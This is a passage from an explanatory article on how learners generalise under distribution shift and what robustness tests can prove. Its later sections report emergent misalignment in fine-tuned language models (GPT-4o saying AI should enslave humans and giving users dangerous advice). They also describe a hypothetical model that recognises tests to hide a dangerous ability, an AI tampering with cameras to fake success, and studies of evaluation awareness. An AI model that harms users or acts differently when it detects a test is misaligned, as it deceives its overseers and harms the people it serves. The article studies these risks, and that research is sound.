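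Another test, for linear boundaries, uses the training data to determine the boundary to within a small margin. The learner accepts only if few test inputs fall where the remaining candidate boundaries disagree. In the earlier example, two boundaries agreed on all the training data but disagreed at the point (1, 4), so an environment concentrated at that point would fail this test.

These methods make no assumptions about the test inputs, but they need a known class of rules. The fast algorithms also need a known type of training distribution, such as one that is a bell curve in every direction. When no rule in the class is perfect, the error guarantee includes a multiple of λ, the term in the distance bound that depends on test labels. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this dependence on λ.

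Learning richer classes also takes more computing time. A rule is monotone if increasing a feature never changes its output from 1 to 0. When there are m two-valued features and no distribution shift, known methods learn monotone rules in time that grows roughly as 2^√m. Any learner that meets the two conditions needs time that grows as 2^(cm), for some positive constant c. Ignoring constants, 100 features would take about a thousand steps in the first case and 10^30 in the second.

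### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Many practical systems use the simpler method of flagging inputs that look unlike the training data. These detectors usually have no examples of the unfamiliar inputs they will meet. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that in several general settings, no learner can reliably detect such inputs. The same group extended the results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

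If a familiar source and an unfamiliar one can produce the same film, the best way to classify that film depends on how common the unfamiliar source is, and the training data don't contain that information. Learning can fail even without this overlap. Fang and colleagues show that detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks can learn to separate every non-overlapping pair of sources only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

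Detection can succeed under narrower assumptions. One theorem covers a finite list of possible training distributions. It requires each distribution to have a single rule that does nearly as well as possible on the familiar inputs and on inputs from every unfamiliar source that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

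*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the requirement by letting the number of training examples depend on the distributions involved. Non-overlap alone is still insufficient, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection is possible if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example, because no unfamiliar input can be that close. The accepted region grows with more examples.

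The number of examples needed can be enormous. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly over a box with sides of length 10τ. Five well-placed examples could cover the box if the inputs have one feature, but at least 3.9 billion are needed if they have ten. An image has thousands of features.

The assumption of a gap also depends on the distance measure. Changing one pixel from red to yellow barely moves a photo in ordinary pixel distance, while two photos of different cats are much further apart. A detector that tolerates the differences between cats would therefore accept the yellow pixel, and a network that learned the XOR rule would give the wrong answer. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties that the worst-case theorems don't assume.

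### Asking for help

CoinRun is hard for detectors because the only change is the position of a small coin. In an experiment Plaut describes, the agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level. His group compared ways of deciding when to ask for help by measuring the average reward at each rate of asking. Two kinds of sophisticated detector did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. They failed to spot goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

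Two simple methods did best. One asked for help when the agent's most probable action had a low probability. The other asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the longer an agent spent on a level without finishing, the more likely it was to have asked. Plaut calls the success of all the methods moderate at best. He also points out that the second method works only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If reaching the wrong goal were fatal, help might come too late.

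For language models, his group tested quitting instead. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks that involved tools such as web browsers, and another language model scored the results from 0 to 3. Instructions to quit in specified risky situations raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The experiment didn't test a prompt that only told the models to be careful, so the gain may not have come from quitting itself.

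Plaut also reports theorems about agents whose mistakes can be permanent. Suppose one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. An agent that learns only by trying actions can't find out which is which until it is too late, but a mentor can show it. Plaut and his co-authors prove that an agent can ask for help at a rate that falls towards zero while its average reward approaches the mentor's. For example, if requests grew as the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million.

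This theorem assumes that a mentor is available, that the rules to be learned have limited complexity and that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Plaut calls the last assumption local generalisation. The agent must also be able to measure similarity exactly, which he concedes is unrealistic.

In a 2026 result by Liaw and Plaut, the agent has no mentor but can choose a safe fallback that always earns zero reward. It tries its trained behaviour only in a region around familiar situations, which it expands cautiously. Its average reward approaches the best achievable, provided that situations are independent draws from one distribution and reward never drops suddenly as situations become less familiar.

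Both theorems therefore need a measure of similarity that fits the task. In Plaut's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray would normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared spots by size in millimetres would treat a dangerous spot as familiar and wouldn't ask for help.

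## Assumptions that learners carry without stating them

Plaut's theorems include explicit requirements for the similarity measure, so a reader can ask whether a medical task meets them. Most neural networks come with no stated assumptions, but they still produce an output for every new input, following one of the many rules that fit the training data. The developers of the cat and dog network may never have thought about the top-left pixel, but the network's inductive bias determines whether a yellow pixel there affects the output. Anyone who uses the network on photos with that yellow pixel is assuming that the bias suits those photos.

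### How the parts of a learner choose a rule

The architecture has a large effect. A convolutional network looks for patterns with small filters, such as a grid of three by three weights, which it slides across the whole picture. The same nine weights apply at every position. If a filter learns to respond to a cat's ear in the left half of the training photos, it responds in the same way to an ear in the right half, even if no training photo had a cat there. A fully connected network has separate weights for each pixel, so what it learns about the left half need not carry over. Choosing a convolutional network therefore amounts to assuming that a shifted pattern is the same pattern. This suits cats, but it suits chest X-rays less well, because a heart on the right side of the chest is a medical finding. (Later layers can recover some information about position, so the bias is not absolute.)

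Strings of brackets give a cleaner comparison. Suppose every training string labelled "valid" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nests them properly, while every other training string does neither. A model could then fit the training data by checking either the counts or the nesting. The string ")(" separates these two rules, because its counts match but its nesting is wrong. In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time, consistently learned a nesting rule, while transformers learned different rules depending on their settings and random seed. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), a large set of models had perfect accuracy on held-out strings from the training distribution, but clustered around different systematic rules on new kinds of string.

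When many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, the optimiser and the starting weights determine which set a model learns. In a small example, a model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example x₁ is twice x₂, and y is 15 times x₂, so any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 15 fit perfectly. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so here it moves w₁ twice as far as w₂. Sign descent, a simplified relative of the optimiser Adam, moves both weights by equal steps.

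| Optimiser | Starting weights | Final weights | Prediction when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0 and 0 | 6 and 3 | 12 |
| Sign descent | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 | 10 |
| Gradient descent | 0 and 15 | 0 and 15 | 0 |

All three models make the same predictions as long as x₁ stays twice x₂.

Optimiser settings can matter in large models too. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compares training runs that start from the same 14-billion-parameter language model and differ in learning rate, which sets the size of each step. One pass through the data at the higher rate gave 90.5% on a reasoning test similar to the training data and 54.3% on an instruction-following test. Two passes at a fifth of that rate gave 88.9% and 41.6%. The comparison is imperfect because the second model also did worse on another reasoning test similar to the training data (39.0% against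 44.3%).

Starting values can matter even when the model has the right form. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a standard model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and only that difference can be estimated from the data. Both β = 0.15 with D = 20 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 give a growth rate of 0.1 a day, but the share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% for the first pair and about 1.5% for the second. The fitting procedure returned different pairs depending on its starting value of D.

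Developers usually pretrain a large network on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it (train it further) on a smaller one. The earlier data therefore influence how the network generalises from the later data. Suppose a language model learns a new behaviour from examples that all begin with the same prefix, such as a line assigning it a role. The examples don't determine whether the behaviour should also appear under other prefixes. In the experiments of *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), an earlier round of fine-tuning that altered the model's default persona made the effects of a second round less confined to the prefix in that second round's examples. This happened in every pairing of first and second rounds.

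### A hundred copies of one language model

The random seed is the number a computer uses to generate the "random" choices in training, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. Nobody chooses a seed for its effect on generalisation, so differences in generalisation between seeds show how much the data and the rest of the learner leave undetermined.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to decide whether one sentence entails another. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of those examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer.

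On ordinary held-out examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and his co-authors then tested the copies on HANS, which is designed to catch shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "entails" whenever every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. Under that rule, "the doctor visited the lawyer" would wrongly entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples that swap the subject and object in this way, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

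The copies performed fairly consistently across seeds on five of the six main categories of example in HANS. Their performance varied widely on the sixth, where the sentences share their words but the first doesn't entail the second. Even the best copies did only modestly better than chance on that category, so no seed produced a copy that had mastered the grammar.

Later work suggests that the copies had learned different kinds of rule rather than the same rule to different degrees. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used syntax, while the others treated a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. The two groups lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training loss with higher loss between them. Once a copy is in one basin, more of the same training is unlikely to move it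 to the other.

### Underspecification across several fields

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from the case where a spurious feature improves accuracy in training, as the hospital of origin did in the X-ray study. In that case, repeating the training should produce the same defect each time, whereas repeated runs of an underspecified procedure give different results.

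They tested this by retraining the same systems with different seeds. They trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The tests of these copies included ImageNet-C, an existing benchmark of ImageNet photos with artificial damage such as pixelation, and ObjectNet, a set of photos of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

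| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies' accuracy varied far more on pixelated photos than on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photos barely predicted its accuracy on degraded ones, although the two often rise together across different architectures. But all the copies in the table did badly after the shift. Their accuracy was more than 50 points lower on pixelated photos than on ordinary ones, while the copies typically differed from each other by two or three points. Whatever the copies share, such as their architecture and training photos, matters much more here than the seed. Copies with similar average accuracy can also disagree on individual photos.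 On ObjectNet, two copies gave different answers to about 51% of the photos, compared with about 25% for ordinary photos of the same kinds of object.

The group trained ten copies of a system that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. The copies' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Ten copies of a skin-disease classifier also varied in accuracy within some groups of skin type, but the group calls those results exploratory because random sampling could explain most of the variation.

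For genetics, they built 1,000 models that predict the pressure inside the eye from DNA. Many genetic variants occur together so reliably that one can stand in for another, and each model used a different selection of stand-ins. The models performed about equally well on British people, but their performance varied much more on people of other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order in both.

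The random seed used in pretraining can also affect how a model generalises. D'Amour and his co-authors pretrained a large version of BERT five times on the same text and fine-tuned each result 20 times. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting models had similar accuracy, but some rated "a woman is walking" as closer to sentences about professions that employ many women. The correlation between this tendency and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The correlation differed systematically between the five pretrained models, so fine-tuning alone didn't account for the variation.

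### Agents that learned another goal

Game-playing agents show the same selection among goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the CoinRun agent that went right instead of getting the coin. They also found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's performance when the coin could be anywhere. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of each level also reached coins in the rest of the level, where they had never seen one.

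The second result is encouraging, because the agents generalised well beyond the region their training covered. With a little variation, "go right" no longer earned the full reward, and the learner happened to adopt the intended goal next. A little variation isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse in a maze game to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they scattered the cheese over a region around the corner, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large. So a learner may keep a convenient rule even if it fits the training data slightly worse than the intended one.

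Langosco and his co-authors suggest that a substitute goal may be easier to learn because it depends on features that are simpler or that the learner's bias already favours, or because it gives the agent feedback more often. In another game, agents earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

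Some learned preferences are arbitrary. An agent trained to reach a yellow line was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They attribute the behaviour to agents detecting the goal through one particular colour channel of the image, and they call the choice of channel arbitrary. Retraining with a different random seed could change the preference, and a few seeds produced agents that behaved unlike nearly all the others.

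### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

A more surprising example has since come from large language models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also behaved differently outside coding. It might say that AI should enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts, and it gave some users dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or attitudes, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning. The researchers call this spread of harmful behaviour beyond the training task emergent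 misalignment.

The training examples fit a narrow rule, "write insecure code when someone asks for code", and also a broad one, "harm the user". Which rule the model moves towards depends on details that a list of coding tasks wouldn't reveal. When the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for instance for teaching, the model did not become similarly misaligned. They hypothesise that the intent the examples convey matters as well as the code.

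Other narrow datasets have similar effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports material. On 168 prompts about other subjects, with eight answers to each, they gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes three more broadly misaligned models, trained on datasets labelled "obvious lies", "malicious fish" and "German cities". Researchers also call such effects "weird generalization".

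Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several training schedules on one dataset to see whether any would steer a model to the narrow rule. They found no convincing case in which the model fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned on other subjects. This suggests that gradient descent reaches the broad rule easily, though a schedule they didn't try might still lead to the narrow one.

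The effect may also be less stable than it appears from these numbers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. At first, a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once. After the researchers normalised the data while preserving its meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The researchers suggest that surface features of the data and the choice of evaluation may explain part of what others have reported. Betley and colleagues had already found more misaligned answers when a question's format resembled the training data. If small details of format can change how a model generalises, its behaviour is even harder to predict from the apparent content of the data.

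### Whether a preference for simplicity describes the bias

If developers could describe a learner's bias exactly, they could state it as an assumption and ask whether the task satisfies it. The leading candidate for such a description is that neural networks favour simple rules. Compression experiments by Goldblum and colleagues support this for data from the training distribution. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) extends the idea to shifted data, drawing on algorithmic information theory, which is based on Kolmogorov complexity.

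He considers an idealised learner that starts with every setting of a network's weights equally likely, within some range. It predicts each label by averaging over the settings, then sees the correct label and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Let V be the share of settings whose outputs match those of some reference network, to within a tolerance ε, on every possible input. Measuring error in bits, where giving a probability of one half to the correct label costs one bit, the bound over n examples is

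learner's total error ≤ reference network's total error + nε + log₂(1/V)

The proof uses the fact that the learner's probability for the whole sequence of labels is an average over all settings. That probability is therefore at least V times the lowest probability given by any matching setting. Taking logarithms turns the factor V into a fixed penalty of log₂(1/V) bits. A simple rule usually has a small penalty, because only some of the weights must take particular values to match it. The proof does not require the inputs to come from a single distribution, so it holds under any shift in them.

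The red-pixel photos show that the bound applies only to a learner that keeps receiving labels. Suppose that every setting of the weights implements either the rule x or the rule x XOR y, and that 1,023 out of every 1,024 settings implement the XOR rule. Red photos leave those proportions unchanged, however many the learner sees. On the first yellow photo, the learner gives the correct answer a probability of 1/1,024, an error of 10 bits. The label then eliminates the XOR rule, and the learner is right from then on. Its total error is 10 bits, which is exactly the bound. But if a developer stops training after the red photos and deploys the network, the network never receives that label and gets every yellow photo wrong.

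The bound therefore suits a learner that keeps receiving correct labels, and it still requires that some network in the class predicts well both before and after the shift. Its penalty depends on the architecture, just as the simplicity of "green" and "grue" depends on the language. Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate V for a real network. He also doubts that every architecture favours the same rules that a preference for short programs would favour. Actual training uses gradient descent from one starting point instead of averaging over all weights.

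A limit on total error also does not limit the harm a single error can do. *Distributional Shifts*, an online introduction to the topic, makes this objection to Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that weights every possible program and favours short ones. Solomonoff induction does not need to assume that the data come from one distribution. Yet a harmful program could make the same predictions as a harmless one until a moment when a wrong answer would be catastrophic, and that answer might add only a few bits to the total error.

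Even if learners do pick up simple rules first, relying on that bias isn't safe, because the simplest rule is often the wrong one. Checking whether two sentences share their words is simpler than parsing them, and going right is simpler than finding a coin. Simplicity alone also gives no reason to expect emergent misalignment in 20% of GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions, rather than 2% or 90%. "Harm the user" is arguably simpler than "harm the user only when writing code", yet most of the answers stayed acceptable.

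In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) measured the bias of small transformers on inputs that the training data did not cover. They trained the models on strings such as "aabb", which consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a follows a b. They then gave the models openings such as "abaa", which already break the second rule, and checked whether the completed string still obeyed the first. It did in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 seeds. With extra training on helpful or misleading examples, they produced models that obeyed the first rule at very different rates but had the same minimal loss on ordinary test strings. The transformers clearly have a bias towards matching the counts, but it showed up in fewer than half of cases, so it is a weak basis for a guarantee.

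Researchers can also describe a bias from experiments rather than theory. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activations on a test question, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Developers could use this to identify in advance the questions likely to get misaligned answers. Applying the method to a new dataset or model assumes that the same pattern holds there.

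### What is out of distribution for a model trained on the web

Stating an assumption also requires specifying the shift, which is hard when the training data include much of the web. The researchers could list the hospitals for the pneumonia classifier, but a language model's training distribution could mean either its pretraining data or its fine-tuning data, and the same question can be familiar from the first and out of distribution for the second. For example, the questions that revealed emergent misalignment were far from the fine-tuning examples about code, but they concerned topics such as boredom and unhappy marriages, which people have discussed at length online.

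Support doesn't give a useful boundary either, because a language model typically gives every possible text some probability above zero. Reizinger and colleagues show that two models can have almost the same average loss and still behave very differently on improbable prompts. Suppose one kind of prompt occurs once in a billion texts, and a model's unusual response to it adds 20 bits of loss each time. The model's average loss rises by 0.00000002 bits per text, which no practical test would detect. But the unusual response would become common if users later sent prompts of that kind every day.

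Rephrased test questions in the training data make it even harder to tell which questions are out of distribution. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open language model, on exact or reworded copies of some of a benchmark's questions. Where this raised accuracy on those questions, it mostly raised accuracy on the benchmark's other questions too, although these had not been copied into the training data. The two gains were within three percentage points of each other, except for exact copies from two of the benchmarks. For two reasoning benchmarks, though, accuracy on a separate test of a similar kind did not improve. Because training on some of a benchmark's questions can raise accuracy on the rest, the lack of an exact match in the training data can't establish that a test question is out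 of distribution.

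## What passing a robustness test shows

Suppose a developer finds inputs that are new to the model, tests the model on them and sees no failures. The value of this result depends on how the developer chose the inputs and on what other kinds of model would also have passed.

### Three hundred tests without a failure

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the probability that it passes n independent random tests in a row is

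(1 − p)^n

A model with a 1% failure rate has about a 4.9% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, and a model that fails more often has a lower chance. A developer who sees 300 passes can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1% on the distribution the tests came from. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a short version of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is more than 30, its risk could still be as high as 3/n. By the same rule, showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

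The tests must be independent random draws from the distribution that the claim covers, and published results don't always show whether they are. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines AI companies' reports of zero or near-zero failure rates. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. Three hundred attempts at one task reveal little about other tasks. A reported "0%" can also hide failures, since four failures in 1,000 tests round to 0%.

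The formula also assumes that the developer fixed the number of tests in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next input produces a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. This limit stays valid when testers watch the results and stop once it is low enough. The method can allow for a difference between the test distribution and the distribution in use, but only if the testers know what the difference is. A limit that ignored the test results and assumed nothing about the distribution would have to be 100%, because there could always be other rare kinds of failure.

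*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests rarely include snow. Suppose one test drive in 1,000 is snowy, and the car always crashes in snow and never otherwise. Its failure rate on the test distribution is 0.1%, so the 1% limit is correct. But a set of 300 random drives has about a 74% chance of including no snow, and a customer in a snowy region would crash on nearly every trip.

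Srivastava proves a lower bound for this kind of case. Let ε be the share of test inputs that are of the decisive kind, δ their share in use, L the difference they make to the average loss, and m the number of random tests. For any method of estimating the loss in use from the test results, the average size of the estimate's error is at least

(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m

for at least one of two models that behave identically on all other inputs. For the snowy region, with δ and L both equal to 1, that is about 18.5 percentage points.

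### Comparing two mechanisms

The 95% in the first calculation means that a model with a high failure rate would rarely pass. It isn't the probability that this model has a low failure rate, which also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different starting assumptions meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions. For example, after 300 passes, two standard assumptions give expected failure rates of 0.33% and 0.17%. The paper recommends using all the available information instead.

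Bayes' rule combines that earlier information with the test result. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70% chance that a model learned the intended rule and a 30% chance that it learned a shortcut. A model with the intended rule would pass a certain test 95% of the time. If a model with the shortcut would also pass 95% of the time, the probability of the intended rule after a pass is

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 70%

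The test has changed nothing. If the shortcut would pass only 10% of the time, the probability becomes

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10) ≈ 96%

In CoinRun, passing a thousand more levels with the coin at the right-hand end would show that the agent's failure rate on such levels is below about 0.3%. It would leave the developer's 70% unchanged, because an agent with either goal would have that low a failure rate. Testing a few levels with the coin somewhere else would distinguish the two goals.

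To use the rule, the developer has to know which mechanisms the test separates, including ones nobody has thought of. Suppose the 30% was really 25% for the known shortcut and 5% for an unknown one that passes as often as the intended rule. After a pass, the probability of the intended rule is about 90%, not 96%. Even if further tests ruled out the known shortcut completely, the probability would rise only to about 93%.

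Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to tests in which people try to make a model produce harmful answers. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, if a model is equally likely to give harmful answers at a rate of 1% or 0.5%, a run with no harmful answers cuts the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts it only to about 44%.

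Kaur also shows that one skilled attempt can be as informative as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose testers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If they fail, they learn as much as they would from about 4,400 benchmark prompts with no harmful answers, at the 0.1% rate. But a high success rate against unsafe models is not enough to make a test informative. If the testers would also succeed against 90% of safe models, they learn nothing from failing about which kind of model they faced.

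### Imaginary models that would pass

Suppose testers want to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the model is a look-up table that contains an expert answer to every question in the test and nothing else. The testers would conclude that the model has the dangerous ability, although it can't answer any other question.

Another imaginary model checks whether each question belongs to the test. A harmless sub-model answers the test questions, and a capable one answers everything else. The testers would conclude that the ability is absent, although the model would show it on every question outside the test.

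Nobody thinks current models work exactly like this. But someone could construct both models for any fixed set of questions, pattern of answers and scoring method, so the score can't rule them out. Any conclusion about other questions therefore relies on an assumption that excludes such models.

Testing on shifted data leaves the same gap. Suppose developers train the cat and dog network on indoor photos (D1), and it then does well on outdoor photos (D2). If the top-left pixel is red in both sets, the rule x and the rule x XOR y both pass. Success on D2 therefore doesn't show how the network will do on D3, a set of photos with yellow pixels. If the developers also test on D3, they face the same question about D4. Optimists cite benchmark studies in which models with higher ordinary accuracy also tended to do better on shifted data, but expecting that pattern to hold for a new kind of shift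 is itself a generalisation from D2 to D3.

### The returns of a Ponzi scheme

*‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates this step with a dialogue about an investment company. Every past investor who withdrew money after two years received 144% of what they had put in. The company's spokesperson claims that expecting the same for new investors is pure observation, with no theory involved. But the record would look the same whether the manager was earning 20% a year or running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The manager's honesty is no more observable than fraud would be, so people need a theory to predict future payments from past ones.

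If everyone withdraws after two years, each group of investors in the scheme has to put in 1.44 times as much as the group before. After ten rounds the scheme needs about 38 times its original intake. Until the new money runs out, investors receive exactly what an honest fund would pay them.

Bernie Madoff's scheme paid investors for more than a decade, through very different market conditions. Each change in the market was a kind of robustness test, and the scheme passed. It collapsed in 2008 under a different shift, when many investors wanted their money back at once. An honest fund with investments it could sell would have survived that shift, so only a test like that could show whether Madoff's fund was honest.

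Yudkowsky chooses between the two explanations using knowledge from outside the record. Earning 20% every year is extremely difficult, whereas a Ponzi scheme needs only a person with familiar motives. He accepts that simple extrapolation is sometimes right. For example, physicists have measured the same electron mass for a century and have no deeper account that predicts a change, so they should expect the same value next year.

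He applies the argument to AI, saying that the good behaviour of today's models isn't enough by itself to predict the behaviour of much more capable ones. The comparison doesn't establish whether AI systems resemble dishonest fund managers. That requires evidence about how training shapes them, just as judging the fund requires knowledge of finance.

### Numbers that only look prime

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses the Fermat test as an example in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* The test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random smaller number a, raises it to the power n and divides the result by n. The number n passes if the remainder is a.

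Fermat's primality test checks whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n, for a chosen a smaller than n. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail quickly. For example, 341 is 11 × 31, and it passes when a is 2, but when a is 3 the remainder is 168 instead of 3. Carmichael numbers aren't prime but pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting one from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime passes more simply because its only prime factor is itself. Repeating the test with other values of a can't distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers, even though they pass for different reasons.

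Carmichael numbers hardly matter if someone picks numbers at random. Below one million there are 43 of them and 78,498 primes, so about 0.05% of the numbers that pass for every a are not prime. But if someone searches for multiples of 3 above 3 that pass, every number they find will be composite, because no prime above 3 is a multiple of 3. The change from random picking to searching is a distribution shift, and it raises the error rate among passing numbers from about 0.05% to 100%.

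Christiano worries about a similar search by AI systems. Suppose a system chooses actions that it predicts will lead to camera images of happy people. Such images ordinarily mean that people are happy, but tampering with the cameras would also produce them. The search may find tampering if that is easier than making people happy.

The Miller–Rabin test can identify composite numbers that pass the Fermat test, because it also checks intermediate powers. With n = 561 and a = 2, the remainder after raising 2 to the power 140 is 67, and squaring 67 gives a remainder of 1. If n were prime, only remainders of 1 and n − 1 would give 1 when squared, so 561 can't be prime. This method needed a new idea, and mathematicians had the Fermat test for a long time before they had one that reliably separates primes from composites.

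ARC hopes that a practical test always exists to tell clearly different mechanisms apart. Christiano knew of no definite counterexample, but didn't consider this strong evidence for the claim. He guessed there was about a 20% chance that some precise version of it is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

### What supports calling a mechanism implausible

Developers are often right to assume that a real model contains no look-up table or hidden sub-model, but a passed test may not be what supports that assumption. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model contains such a sub-model. A model with the sub-model always passes the test, so a pass can't make the sub-model less likely. If the developer thought the model had a 50% chance of failing, a pass doubles the probability of the sub-model to 1 in 500.

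Developers do have a good reply to the look-up table hypothesis. A look-up table can't hold answers to questions that testers wrote after training ended, so good results on new questions are strong evidence against it. This argument depends on when testers wrote the questions and whether they kept them out of the training data. The experiments with Olmo 3 showed that this can be hard to establish when the training data contains reworded test questions.

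New questions provide no evidence against the sub-model if it recognises tests by features that the new questions also have. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as how developers trained the model. Nothing in the pneumonia classifier's training would have rewarded it for distinguishing a hospital's test from ordinary use, so there is little reason to suspect that it could. That judgement is reasonable, but it rests on beliefs about what training produces. Experience with earlier models supports those beliefs, so the developer is also assuming that the new model resembles the old ones. This assumption is weaker for language models, which are trained on text about AI testing and can often detect when they are being tested.

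### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use. To calculate how it affects the value of a pass, we can replace the shortcut in the 70/30 example with a rival model that behaves badly 90% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does.

| Share of tests the rival recognises | Chance that the rival passes one test | Probability of the intended rule after a pass |
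|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 96% |
| 50% | 55% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 69% |

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether it seemed to come from an evaluation. The AUC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues) studied 15 open models and found that this ability grows with model size.

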